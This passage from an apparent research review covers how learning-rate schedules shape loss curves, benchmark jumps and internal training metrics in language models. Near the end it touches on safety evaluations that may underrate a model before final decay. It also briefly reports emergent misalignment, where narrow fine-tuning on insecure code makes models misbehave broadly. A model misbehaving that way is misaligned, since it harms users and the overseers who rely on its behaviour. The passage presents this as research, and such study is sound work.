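For a run of T steps at a constant rate, the penalty includes the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1), which grows like the logarithm of T. A cooldown removes this growth. If no gradient is larger than G and each schedule uses its best peak rate, the bound has the form c × D × G/√T. For a run of 100,000 steps, c is about 3.6 at a constant rate and about 2.7 with a linear cooldown over the last 20%. The bound drops suddenly when the cooldown starts, much like the validation loss of a 210-million-parameter language model.

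An upper bound can fall when the loss does not, so Schaipp and colleagues also calculated lower bounds from worst-case examples. These showed the same drop. The team then ran gradient descent on a two-variable convex problem, and the actual loss dropped in the same way. That problem has no text, neural network or abilities to acquire, so the characteristic drop in loss cannot by itself be evidence that a model has acquired an ability.

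The bound shows a clear drop only if the gradients do not shrink towards zero. The slope of |x|, for example, is always 1 or −1, so a step of 0.1 from x = 0.03 lands on −0.07, and the next step returns to 0.03. Even without noise, the loss alternates between 0.03 and 0.07 while the rate stays the same. On a parabola without noise, the gradient vanishes at the minimum, so training settles there at any stable rate, leaving no excess loss for decay to remove. With noise, the average squared gradient on the parabola is h²x² + σ², which never falls below σ². Schaipp and colleagues leave open whether gradient noise or sharp corners in the loss keep the gradients large in language models.

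They acknowledge gaps in this account. The theorem is for stochastic gradient descent, while most of the training curves come from Adam or AdamW. The theory also assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have, and they can't explain why it still matches so well. Still, the theory implies that the best peak learning rate for a full linear decay is about twice the best peak rate for a schedule with a 20% cooldown, and experiments with a 124-million-parameter model agreed almost perfectly.

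### Comparing the two accounts

The two accounts are more similar than their descriptions suggest. In both, a larger cumulative learning rate means more progress, while a high current rate keeps the loss high. Wen and colleagues' two-variable loss is also convex. The shape of the loss curve therefore isn't enough to choose between the accounts, and if only that shape needs explaining, the convex account is simpler.

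The river-valley account includes more claims about the model. It separates progress made before the decay from jitter removed during it, and identifies the kinds of prediction that should improve. Testing those claims requires evidence from inside the model or from individual tokens, which is so far more limited than the evidence for the loss curve. Neither account rules out a new ability appearing during decay. It is a separate question whether benchmark scores rise for the same reason that the loss falls.

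### What happens during the cooldown

In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) compared cooldowns of different shapes from the same starting point. They trained a 210-million-parameter model for 26,400 steps, then lowered the learning rate to zero over another 6,600. The table gives the rate as a share of its peak, calculated from their formulas.

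| Cooldown shape | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | Where the rate falls fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75% | 50% | 25% | same speed throughout |
| Cosine | 85% | 50% | 15% | middle |
| Mirror cosine | 65% | 50% | 35% | both ends |
| Square | 94% | 75% | 44% | end |
| Square root | 50% | 29% | 13% | start |
| Lowered linear 0.7 | 53% | 35% | 18% | immediate cut to 70%, then even |

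Validation perplexity, the exponential of the loss, closely followed the shape of the learning rate in each case. The steepest improvement should therefore come early with a square-root cooldown and late with a square one, even though both start from the same model at the same step. A researcher who dated a transition by the steepest part of the loss curve could get quite different dates for the two runs.

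The final perplexity also varied. To see why, Dremov and colleagues repeated each cooldown with different orderings of the same data and averaged the weights of the resulting models. They define bias as the gap between this averaged model and a better reference model trained for longer on the same data, and variance as how much worse the individual models are, on average, than the averaged one. Shapes that keep the rate high for longer, such as square, tend to have lower bias and higher variance than those that cut it sharply at the start. The square-root and lowered linear 0.7 shapes had the best balance, and the same pattern held in a 60-million-parameter model and on a second dataset.

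The final loss also depends on the optimizer's settings and on when the decay starts. Changing how long AdamW's running averages retain past gradients affected the final perplexity about as much as changing the cooldown shape. In one of Wen and colleagues' runs, a decay that began right after a loss spike ended with a validation loss 0.02 higher than a decay that avoided the spike. The two decays also differed in length (6% and 8% of the run), but changing the length between 8% and 12% made little difference, so the spike is the more likely cause.

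Several measurements by Dremov and colleagues fit the idea of shrinking jitter. At the start of the cooldown, new gradients tended to point against the optimizer's running average of earlier ones, as they would if the weights kept overshooting. By the end, they were slightly aligned with that average. Plots of the loss surface showed a valley at the start and only a basin at the end. I give the plots less weight because one axis runs from the model before the cooldown to the better model after it, so the loss is bound to be lower at the far end.

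The cooldown also changes how much recent text affects the model. Before the cooldown, perplexity was clearly lower on recently seen batches. Afterwards, this advantage had faded for the last batches, which the model trained on at a learning rate close to zero. If developers introduce new data during a cooldown, the last of it may have little effect.

### Abrupt drops and gradual decay

A single large cut in the learning rate produces a visible break in the loss curve, while linear or cosine decay spreads the same reduction over many steps. Schaipp and colleagues tested a mid-training cut on models with 124 and 210 million parameters. After 40,000 steps they lowered the rate, in one case from 0.001 to 0.000525, and kept it there until the final cooldown. The loss dropped suddenly after the cut, as the bound implied, but then fell more slowly than expected.

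They spread this cut over 1,000 steps as a precaution, but making it in one step did not change the result significantly. That is plausible if the steep directions adjust within a few hundred steps, because both versions would then look almost the same over a run of 100,000 steps or more. The lower rate reduced the final loss by around 0.01, which in the 100,000-step run was equivalent to about 6% more training.

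The type of decay also affects how close training stays to the stability limit. Cai and colleagues ran their stability test on checkpoints from before and after the learning rate fell. Cosine decay gradually widened the gap between the actual rate and the critical rate, at which their simulations became unstable. An abrupt cut widened the gap immediately, because it lowered the actual rate before the weights had much time to change.

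After some cuts, the critical rate later fell back towards the new learning rate and training returned to the edge of stability, but after a large enough cut, the critical rate stayed well above the learning rate for the rest of the observed run. A moderate cut can therefore make a measure of curvature start to change much later, when the learning rate is constant and the schedule seems an unlikely cause.

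## Do capabilities also jump during decay, and are those gains real?

Benchmark scores often jump during decay, and the finished model does answer more questions correctly. But the falling learning rate explains only part of the gain, because developers often switch to better training data at the same time. In the most detailed comparison available, decay on the old data produced most of the gain on general multiple-choice tests but none of the gain in mathematics.

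### Scores before and after decay

The OLMo 2 models have one of the fullest public records. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports their scores before and after the final learning-rate decay, when new data was also introduced. The average below covers ten benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems).

| Parameters | Tokens before the final decay | Tokens per decay run | Average score | MMLU | GSM8K |
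|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4 trillion | 50 billion | 31.9 → 43.7 | 26.9 → 44.3 | 3.3 → 43.8 |
| 7 billion | 4 trillion | 50 billion | 53.0 → 62.9 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 24.1 → 67.5 |
| 13 billion | 5 trillion | 100 or 300 billion | 58.9 → 68.3 | 63.4 → 67.5 | 37.3 → 75.1 |
| 32 billion | 7 trillion | 100 or 300 billion | 66.3 → 73.3 | 72.9 → 74.9 | 56.2 → 78.8 |

The three larger models are averages of several decay runs, which adds a little to their scores.

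The 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a maths test, nearly tripled during a decay about 1% as long as the training before it. Other scores changed far less. The same model gained 2.5 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and the 1-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. A general reduction in noise would not obviously improve maths so much more than other skills.

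Lucie-7B, a multilingual model, had a similar jump. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 6.7% to 23.5% during a final linear decay, according to *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025). Its developers also introduced four new datasets for that stage and increased the share of maths text.

### Separating the decay from the new data

Many recent runs begin the decay and change the data mix at the same time. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120.6-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained on 25 trillion tokens. At 20 trillion, NVIDIA began the decay and switched to mostly high-quality data. In *Tucano 2 Cool*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) also used a separate data mix for the decay stage of their Portuguese models.

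When the data mix and learning rate change together, it is easy to credit the wrong one for an improvement. *MiniLingua* (2025) reports a sharp drop in loss during the final decay of a small model for European languages, and attributes it to raising the share of high-quality text to 30% for that phase. But loss also drops during decay when the data stays the same, so this run isn't enough to show that the new data caused the drop.

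A better test starts several runs from one checkpoint and gives them the same decay but different data. The OLMo 2 team did this with the 7-billion-parameter model after 4 trillion tokens, training each run on another 50 billion tokens. The maths column shows accuracy on a sample of 200 GSM8K questions.

| Data during the decay | General multiple choice | Generative tasks | MMLU | Maths sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
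| Starting checkpoint, no decay | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Original mix | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Filtered web text, more code and reference works | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Filtered web text and instructions | 74.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Filtered web text and maths | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
| Filtered web text, maths and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

Decay on the original mix raised the general multiple-choice score by 4.4 points, and the fullest new mix added another 1.7. On generative tasks, where the model writes its own answer, the original mix added only 1.3 points and the new one another 5.7. The maths score fell by 1.5 points, or only three questions, on the original mix and was 19.5 points higher on the fullest new mix.

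The mix with instructions but no dedicated maths source still reached 46.0 on the maths sample. The instructions either contained useful worked problems or helped the model express mathematical ability it already had.

No branch continued on the original mix without the final decay, so the 4.4 points include the benefit of training on 50 billion more tokens, which is probably small after 4 trillion. The model had already completed four fifths of a cosine schedule, so its learning rate was well below the peak, and a decay from the peak might have raised scores more. No branch used the new data without the decay, so the table doesn't show whether the data needed a falling rate to have its full effect.

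In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that the effect of curated data depends on the schedule. They trained models with cosine and warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedules, with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. WSD with curated data had the best average score. With cosine decay, the curated data slightly lowered the score. The team suspects that a model needs time to adjust to new data and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this.

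Much shorter decays show how strongly the data can affect one skill. The OLMo 2 team ran "microanneals", small decay runs on roughly equal amounts of maths and general text, though the exact shares varied. One run of 576 million tokens raised the maths score from 28.5 to 63.5. Two others used synthetic maths problems from the same source. The score fell to 25.0 with solutions in annotated code and rose to 65.5 with a version in ordinary language. The ordinary-language run was about twice as long, but the learning rate fell to zero in both, so decay alone can't explain the 40-point gap.

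Li, Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with their 1.9-billion-parameter model. They ran two 50,000-step decays from one checkpoint, both with more curated data than before. Adding 7% instruction data to one decay raised its final MMLU score from 43.75 to 51.21 and its GSM8K score from 12.81 to 28.89, but lowered its HellaSwag score from 63.21 to 57.80. Scores rose sharply at the start of both decays, but it is unclear how much of that rise came from the curated data, because neither decay kept the earlier data mix.

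A decay can also leave a model slightly worse on a given test. In *KletterMix* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored about 38.3 on German benchmarks before the decay, 39.4 after a decay on one German dataset, and 37.6 after a decay on another. In a 7-billion-parameter model, replacing 20% of the decay data with German text raised the German average by 4.5 points and the English average by only 0.3.

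The Index model's scores also jumped while the learning rate was constant and the data mix unchanged. For the first trillion tokens, they stayed around 26 on MMLU and 27 on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Between 1 and 1.2 trillion tokens, they rose to about 33 and 36. Li, Zhang and colleagues can't explain the jump. The early scores were close to the 25 expected from random guessing on these four-option tests, so the model may have started using the answer format properly, but this is untested.

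### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

Some final data mixes contain material that closely resembles the benchmarks. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a decay stage of about 6.58 trillion tokens, with data that includes paraphrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks. These questions make up only about 0.05% of the pool but still total around 3 billion tokens. A model trained on them may improve on questions of the same kind without improving as much elsewhere.

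Benchmarks that developers don't use when choosing the data are a better check, and the OLMo 2 team held some back. During the final stage, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 44.6 to 50.4 on AGIEval (questions from human exams), from 27.4 to 31.0 on a harder version of MMLU, and from 74.6 to 78.0 on TriviaQA (general knowledge). These gains suggest that the model improved on more than the benchmarks that guided the data choices. GSM8K was also officially held out, but the team used 200 of its test questions to choose data and included its training questions in the mix, so the gain on it is weaker evidence of general mathematical ability.

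### How a scoring rule enlarges a small gain

A strict scoring rule can turn a small improvement into a large jump. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, a model with per-token accuracy p gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. The table shows how this probability changes when p rises from 0.90 to 0.95.

| Answer length | Exact-match accuracy before | Exact-match accuracy after |
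|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 90% | 95% |
| 5 tokens | 59% | 77% |
| 20 tokens | 12% | 36% |
| 50 tokens | 0.5% | 7.7% |

A modest drop in loss during decay can produce a large rise in an exact-match score for the same reason. If the average loss on the tokens of a correct answer falls by δ, the probability of producing the whole answer rises by a factor of exp(L × δ), where L is the number of tokens. Raising the per-token probability from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers the loss by about 0.054, which nearly triples the probability of producing a 20-token answer.

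Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many seemingly sudden jumps in ability as models grow come from the choice of measure, and that smoother measures show gradual improvement. The same argument applies to learning-rate decay, because the way per-token accuracy affects the measured score doesn't depend on why that accuracy rose.

One objection is that errors are often not independent. If a model gets 90% of answers completely right and every token wrong in the rest, its per-token and exact-match accuracy are both 90%. If errors keep this pattern, raising per-token accuracy to 95% raises exact-match accuracy by only five points. Another objection is that Baherwani and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, in the experiments described earlier, found some jumps that remain under continuous measures. An exact-match jump can also matter in practice, since one wrong token may stop a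 program from running.

The scoring rule alone can't explain the OLMo 2 maths result. The team scored every branch the same way, and decay on the original data mix produced no gain for the rule to enlarge. Lower loss also doesn't always raise scores. In a test during Nemotron 3 Super's training, switching to higher numerical precision improved the loss but produced no sustained benchmark gains.

Reporting the higher of two scores can also create a bend. Li, Zhang and colleagues did this for HellaSwag and two sets of science questions called ARC. One score came from comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts, and the other from comparing those of the answer letters. Suppose the full-text score holds steady at 43% while the letter score climbs from 25% to 60%. The reported score stays at 43% until the letter score overtakes it, then rises. Instruction data raised the score on the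 harder ARC set from 42.75 to 59.57, and some of that gain may come from learning to answer by letter.

### Does decay reveal abilities or teach them?

There are two main explanations for gains that don't come from new data. The model may already have the ability, but noise in the weights interferes with it until the learning rate falls. Or a high learning rate may prevent the model from learning some patterns at all, so it learns them only during decay.

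The best evidence for the first explanation comes from averaging the weights of several checkpoints, which reduces noise without further training. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers at ByteDance split a run into two branches at 1.4 trillion tokens. They kept the learning rate constant in one and decayed it in the other, training each for 250 billion tokens. Averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch scored higher than both branches at first, and about as well as the decayed branch later. *WSM* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for this by showing how to weight each checkpoint so that the average approximates a particular decay.

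These results concern overall scores, so they don't rule out a particular ability that appears only after a real decay. The averaged weights also differ from the weights of every checkpoint used in the average, so it is slightly imprecise to say that the ability was already "in" any one checkpoint.

Averaging models doesn't replace further training. Dremov and colleagues ran four short decays on separate portions of data and averaged the resulting models. The average was better than the individual models but worse than a single longer run on the same data with the same total compute.

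An experiment with different learning rates also fits the first explanation. The OLMo 2 team trained four models at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.0012 for 300 billion tokens, then decayed each model's rate to zero over 50 billion. The higher-rate models had a higher loss before the decay, but all four ended with almost the same loss, so the loss of the higher-rate models fell more. The models' final average scores on nine multiple-choice tasks were between 62.5 and 64.1. The simplest reading is that a higher rate hid more of what the model had already learned, though the higher-rate models could also have caught up by learning more during the decay.

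Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, show that the second explanation can also be right. They prove it for a two-layer network whose training examples contain two kinds of pattern. One kind is noisy, but a straight boundary can separate its classes. The other has three nearby points on a line, z − ζ, z and z + ζ, and no straight boundary can separate its classes because the middle point belongs to one class and the outer two to the other.

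Let g be the part of the network's output that depends on the second pattern. To classify the three points correctly, the network has to make

g(z + ζ) + g(z − ζ) − 2g(z)

clearly negative. For a linear function, this expression is zero. Li, Wei and Ma prove that at a high learning rate it stays close to zero until the decay, with a bound that shrinks roughly as d^(−1/4), where d is the dimension of the pattern. The noise keeps changing which hidden units are active, so the network can't hold the arrangement it needs. After the rate falls, the active units change much less, and the network learns the pattern.

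They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, the image dataset used in the warmup experiments, by adding a 7-by-7-pixel patch that helped identify the class. About 64% of the training images contained both a picture and a patch, 16% only a patch and 20% only a picture. A network with a low learning rate learned the patch very quickly, while one that started with a high rate learned it only after the rate fell at epoch 30.

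The low-rate network learned the patch early and relied on it, so it learned less from the pictures. It reached about 70% accuracy on images without patches, compared with about 83% for a similar network trained on the full original dataset. A third network had a low learning rate but extra internal noise until epoch 30, and it too learned the patch only after the noise was reduced. This suggests that noise delayed the learning and that the high learning rate was one source of noise.

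*How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on artificial and real datasets. It proposes that a high initial learning rate keeps a network from memorizing noisy data, and that decay helps the network learn complex patterns.

Each explanation can be true of different abilities in the same model. For overall language-model scores, the averaging results favour the first, because averaging can produce most of the benefit of decay without any training at a low rate. The patch experiment is strong evidence that a high rate can delay learning, but it used an image classifier that saw the same pictures many times. The effect may be weaker in language models, which see much of their training text only once or a few times. The OLMo 2 maths gains can't show which explanation is right, because the model was learning from new data as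 the rate fell.

### Why undecayed checkpoints understate the finished model

A checkpoint from before decay has had less training than the finished model, and it still has the noise that decay would remove. While the learning rate was constant in Nemotron 3 Super's training, averaged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than ordinary ones across 12 benchmarks. The gap narrowed during decay and had almost disappeared by the end.

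This problem was central to the dispute between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups over the best model size for a given amount of computing power. Both groups described the best size as proportional to C^a, where C is the computing power. Kaplan's group found that a was 0.88, so with ten times as much computing power, the best model would be about 7.6 times as large. Hoffmann's group found that a was about 0.5, which implies a model about 3.2 times as large.

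Kaplan's group used a cosine schedule designed for about 131 billion tokens. For the compute budgets in dispute, the best training length was at most 10 billion tokens, by which point the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. Their measurements therefore came from models trained with almost no decay. Hoffmann's group attributed the difference between the two groups' scaling rules to decay, but had shown only that a schedule longer than the training run raises the loss.

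Porian and colleagues tested that explanation with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the Kaplan setup and then corrected it step by step. These are the exponents on one of their two datasets:

| Setup | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the Kaplan setup | 0.835 |
| After counting the computing cost of the last layer | 0.706 |
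| After also shortening warmup for small models | 0.602 |
| After also matching cosine decay to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Constant rate again, with optimizer settings tuned for each size | 0.497 |

Adding decay changed the exponent by only about 0.03, and the final setup matched Hoffmann's result without decay. But decay substantially lowered the loss, and the benefit grew with computing power.

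Losses measured before decay can be too high and still rank model sizes correctly. Suppose three models of different sizes are trained with the same amount of compute and have losses of 3.08, 3.00 and 3.05 before decay. If decay lowers each loss by 0.10, the second model is still the best. But comparing the first model after decay (2.98) with the second before decay (3.00) would wrongly favor the first.

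Comparing undecayed checkpoints can also be misleading when the runs used different learning rates. In the OLMo 2 experiment, higher rates gave a lower training loss early on and a higher one later, but the difference almost vanished after decay. Porian and colleagues also studied only loss, with models of up to 901 million parameters, so their result doesn't show how much an undecayed checkpoint understates a particular ability.

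### Safety evaluations during training

A developer that tests for dangerous abilities before the final decay may underestimate the finished model. The average gap in Nemotron 3 Super is only 2 to 4 points, but the gap can be much larger for tasks that require a long, exact answer. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards once a model completes 30% of such tasks. In the 20-token example above, the checkpoint would be well below that threshold at 12%, but the finished model would exceed it at 36%.

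The data used in the final stage can matter even more. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies whether removing hazardous text from the training data makes open models safer. Its final stage used about 50 billion tokens, with a larger share of scientific text than OLMo 2 had used, to help its comparison model do well on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. An evaluation before this stage would have tested a model not yet trained on that material.

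Averaging checkpoints takes little compute and estimates what the model can do with less noise, but it leaves out anything the model would learn from the final data. A closer test is to branch from the current checkpoint, decay the learning rate on the planned final mix and evaluate the result, though this can take a lot of compute. The Nemotron team estimates that about four dedicated decay runs on a schedule like theirs could use 4 trillion tokens, or roughly 16% of pretraining compute.

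Microanneals might give developers an early warning using less compute than a full decay. Since 576 million tokens were enough to more than double a maths score, a short decay on biology or security text might show how close a model is to a dangerous level. A low score would be weaker evidence than a high one, because the full decay may use thousands of times as much data. The developer would still need to repeat the evaluation on the final weights. If an undecayed checkpoint is already over the limit, the developer has little reason to wait for the decay before adding safeguards.

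## Which internal signs of a sudden change also respond to the schedule?

Developers can look for a sudden change without waiting for benchmark scores. Training programs routinely log the size of the gradients and weights, and comparing saved checkpoints shows how far and in which direction the weights have moved. A spike or bend in one of these measurements may be the first sign that a model is reorganizing. But the learning rate affects all of them, either directly or through weight decay, and some respond to a schedule event only thousands of steps later.

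### Gradient norm

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient, ‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + …), with one term per weight. A falling learning rate can lower or raise the norm.

The downward push comes from shrinking jitter. On the noisy parabola from the section on decay, with curvature h and gradient noise of variance σ², the mean squared gradient settles at

2σ²/(2 − ηh)

When ηh is 1.5, the mean squared gradient is 4σ². A tenfold cut in the learning rate lowers it to about 1.08σ², which makes the typical gradient about half as long. In a flatter direction, where ηh is 0.1, the same cut shortens the gradient by only about 2%.

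Weight decay and normalization layers together push the gradient norm up. A normalization layer rescales the output of the layer before it, so doubling that layer's weights leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The gradient with respect to those weights is perpendicular to them, and its size is inversely proportional to their norm. If weight decay halves the weights, the gradient doubles even though the predictions stay the same.

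Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, shows how the schedule enters. For plain stochastic gradient descent, with λ now standing for the strength of weight decay,

‖w(t + 1)‖² = (1 − ηλ)² × ‖w(t)‖² + η² × ‖g(t)‖²

Weight decay shrinks the first term, and the perpendicular gradient step adds the second. When the two effects cancel, and the very small λ² term is ignored,

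‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2λ/η)

A lower learning rate therefore raises the ratio. Defazio tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier. At a constant rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the formula gives a ratio of 0.045, and layers that started with different ratios quickly converged to that value. Under a cosine schedule, the ratios matched the formula for most of the run. Near the end they rose steeply, but less than predicted, because small steps change the weights slowly.

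In a 120-million-parameter language model trained on 200 billion tokens with cosine decay, the gradient norm more than doubled near the end of training. Defazio notes that a run of 10 billion tokens is too short to show this rise, probably because the weights need many steps to shrink. He removed most of the rise by lowering weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, which keeps the predicted ratio constant. The corrected run also had a lower loss, so the late rise was not necessary for learning.

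Weight decay can raise the gradient norm even when no schedule lowers the learning rate. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) discusses Schedule-Free Learning, a method that averages weights instead of decaying the learning rate. The gradient norm more than doubled over a run with a weight decay of 0.05 but was steadier with 0.002.

Corrêa and colleagues trained a 670-million-parameter model whose gradient norm rose during warmup, stayed stable at the constant learning rate, and gradually fell over a 35,000-step learning-rate decay. They interpret the fall as convergence to a final state. However, the share of Portuguese text also rose from 54% to 75% when the decay began, and the run used Muon for most of the weights. The curve alone can't show whether the data, the optimizer or shrinking jitter outweighed weight decay's upward effect on the norm.

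During warmup, a gradient spike can be a sign of failure. Gaido, Papi and colleagues (*The Warmup Dilemma*, 2025) trained 878-million-parameter speech recognition models with warmups of different shapes that all reached the same peak learning rate at step 50,000. One run had huge gradient spikes between steps 25,000 and 30,000 and never converged. Its learning rate then was only about 10% higher than in a run that did converge.

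Both successful runs had a step-like drop in perplexity, but at different times. On English speech it came at about step 20,000 with one warmup and 23,000 with the other, and on Italian at about 22,000 and 26,000. The shape of the warmup apparently moved the drop, though Gaido and colleagues ran each version only once. The cumulative learning rate doesn't predict when the drop comes, since at the English drop it was about twice as high in the run where the drop came earlier.

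A researcher can correct a recorded gradient curve by multiplying each layer's gradient norm by its weight norm. If the weight norm falls from 10 to 5 and the gradient norm rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the product stays at 2, so the rise came only from smaller weights. The correction is exact only for layers whose scale doesn't affect the output, and it doesn't remove the effect of jitter.

### Weight norm

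The weight norm, ‖w‖, is the length of the weight vector, usually measured one layer at a time. AdamW rescales the gradient, so without momentum, a step on C weights has a length of about η√C, however large the gradients are.

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, treat these steps as random. Each one adds about η²C to the squared weight norm, while weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². The two cancel at

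‖w‖ = √(ηC/(2λ))

A tenfold cut in the learning rate therefore lowers the equilibrium norm by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. But the weights approach the new equilibrium slowly, because each step closes only a fraction 2ηλ of the gap in the squared norm. With λ = 0.1, the gap halves about every 11,600 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and about every 116,000 steps at 0.00003. If the rate drops abruptly from 0.0003 to 0.00003, the weight norm is only 2.7% lower after 10,000 steps.

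This mechanism can explain a bend or a long decline in the weight norm much more easily than a jump. In an image classifier with cosine decay, Kosson and colleagues found that the weights fell out of equilibrium late in training because they couldn't shrink fast enough. In Defazio's long language-model run, the weight norm fell rapidly under AdamW and was far more stable with his correction.

The weight norm can also change early in a run simply because its initial value was far from equilibrium. A correction should therefore use the whole schedule, not just the current learning rate. Starting from a measured norm, a researcher can calculate the expected one step by step:

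n²(t + 1) = (1 − η(t) × λ)² × n²(t) + η(t)² × C

and then plot the measured norm divided by n. A sudden departure from 1 is more interesting than a bend in the original curve, because it means that the updates have stopped behaving like random steps. It still isn't proof of a new ability, since the formula is only approximate when momentum is high or a layer's scale affects the output.

More detailed measures of the weights can also depend on the schedule. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) tracks the singular values of weight matrices, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. It finds that the learning rate sets a stability limit for the distribution of these values, so a schedule that changes the rate also moves that limit.

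### Update size and rotation

The update size is the distance the weights move in one step, ‖w(t + 1) − w(t)‖. Under AdamW it's roughly proportional to the learning rate, so it rises during warmup and falls during decay whatever the model is learning. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) reports much smaller updates during decay than while the learning rate was constant, both in a 160-million-parameter language model and in a small image classifier.

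Dividing by the learning rate removes this direct effect. For random gradients, Kosson and colleagues' formula then gives a typical change per weight of

√((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁))

With the common momentum setting β₁ = 0.9, this is 0.23. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports a similar value of about 0.2 throughout training in all the models studied, apparently before multiplication by the learning rate. If successive gradients were identical, the value would approach 1. A temporary rise in the corrected update size could therefore mean that successive gradients have become more similar, a change that could be hard to see in the raw update size.

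Rotation is the angle between the weights before and after a step. It is often more informative than distance, because only the direction of the weights matters in a layer whose scale doesn't affect the output. Without momentum, dividing the step length by the equilibrium norm gives the angle in radians:

η√C ÷ √(ηC/(2λ)) = √(2ηλ)

With λ = 0.1, the angle is about 0.0077 radians at a learning rate of 0.0003 and 0.0024 at 0.00003. Momentum with β₁ = 0.9 multiplies both angles by 0.23. Kosson and colleagues call this settled state rotational equilibrium. Their predictions closely matched the rotation they measured in ResNet-50 and a modified 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

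The lower angle applies only once the weight norm has settled. Right after an abrupt tenfold cut in the learning rate, the steps are ten times shorter but the weights are as large as before, so the angle drops to about 0.0008. It then climbs to 0.0024 over several hundred thousand steps as the weights shrink. A plot would show rotation rising threefold at a constant learning rate, long after the cut that caused it. Dividing the measured angle by η/‖w‖, using the measured weight norm, removes both the drop and the climb.

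The table compares the immediate and eventual effects of a tenfold cut in the learning rate, for a layer whose scale doesn't affect the output. The comparison is based on the assumption that gradient noise changes only because the weight norm changes.

| Measure | Immediately after the cut | After settling, plain gradient descent | After settling, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | unchanged | 1.8 times as large | 3.2 times as large |
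| Weight norm | unchanged | 1.8 times smaller | 3.2 times smaller |
| Update size | 10 times smaller | 5.6 times smaller | 10 times smaller |
| Rotation per step | 10 times smaller | 3.2 times smaller | 3.2 times smaller |

### The direction of movement

A turn in the path of the weights might seem safer evidence than a change in step length. The local cosine measure looks for such turns by comparing the weights v at step t with those k steps earlier and later:

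a = v(t − k) − v(t)

b = v(t + k) − v(t)

cosine = (a · b)/(‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

On a straight path, a and b point in opposite directions, so the cosine is −1. The cosine is 0 at a right-angled turn and +1 if the weights reverse and retrace their path.

If a lower learning rate shortens every step in the window by the same factor c, the numerator and denominator both shrink by c², so the cosine stays the same. The plot can still change if it leaves out points where the weights moved less than a fixed threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses five steps on each side and, to suppress noise, omits points where the weights moved less than 0.0035.

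Suppose the weights move 0.005 in five steps at the peak learning rate. If they follow the same path at lower rates, they pass the threshold only when the rate is above 70% of its peak. The plotted curve would then start at around step 70 of a 100-step linear warmup and stop about 30% of the way through a linear decay to zero. The plot would not show any turn outside that stretch.

When the weights are jittering, the learning rate can also change the cosine itself. Averaged over many noisy parabolas with the same curvature, the cosine is

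(1 − (1 − ηh)^k)/2

With k = 5 and ηh = 0.5, a tenfold cut in the learning rate lowers the cosine from 0.48 to 0.11, even though nothing has been learned and the centre of the jitter hasn't moved.

A better comparison uses windows with the same cumulative learning rate. In this example, widening the window from 5 to 50 steps after the cut brings the cosine back to 0.46. On a straight path, the wider window also keeps the distance moved about the same, so the threshold doesn't exclude points just because the rate fell. Plotting the excluded points in a lighter colour would show where the threshold still matters.

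Longer stretches of the path also need a comparison with chance. Belloni and colleagues found that the weights moved in one main direction while the learning rate was constant and in a different one during the cooldown, and that each direction accounted for at least about 40% of the variation in the weights. But a long random walk in many dimensions has about 61% of its variation along one direction, and two separate stretches of it would usually have different main directions.

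The stronger evidence is that the weights moved along directions of higher curvature early in the cooldown than just before it. This happened in both the language model and the image classifier, so a change of direction at the start of the cooldown doesn't need an explanation specific to language.

### Emergent misalignment in small adapters

These measurements matter for safety when researchers use them to detect a harmful change in behaviour. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more broadly. Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by training models on insecure code. Turner and colleagues then reproduced it with a very small adapter and reported a sharp transition.

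An adapter is a set of extra weights that researchers train while keeping the original model fixed. A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two vectors, so it's easy to follow the direction in which each vector moves.

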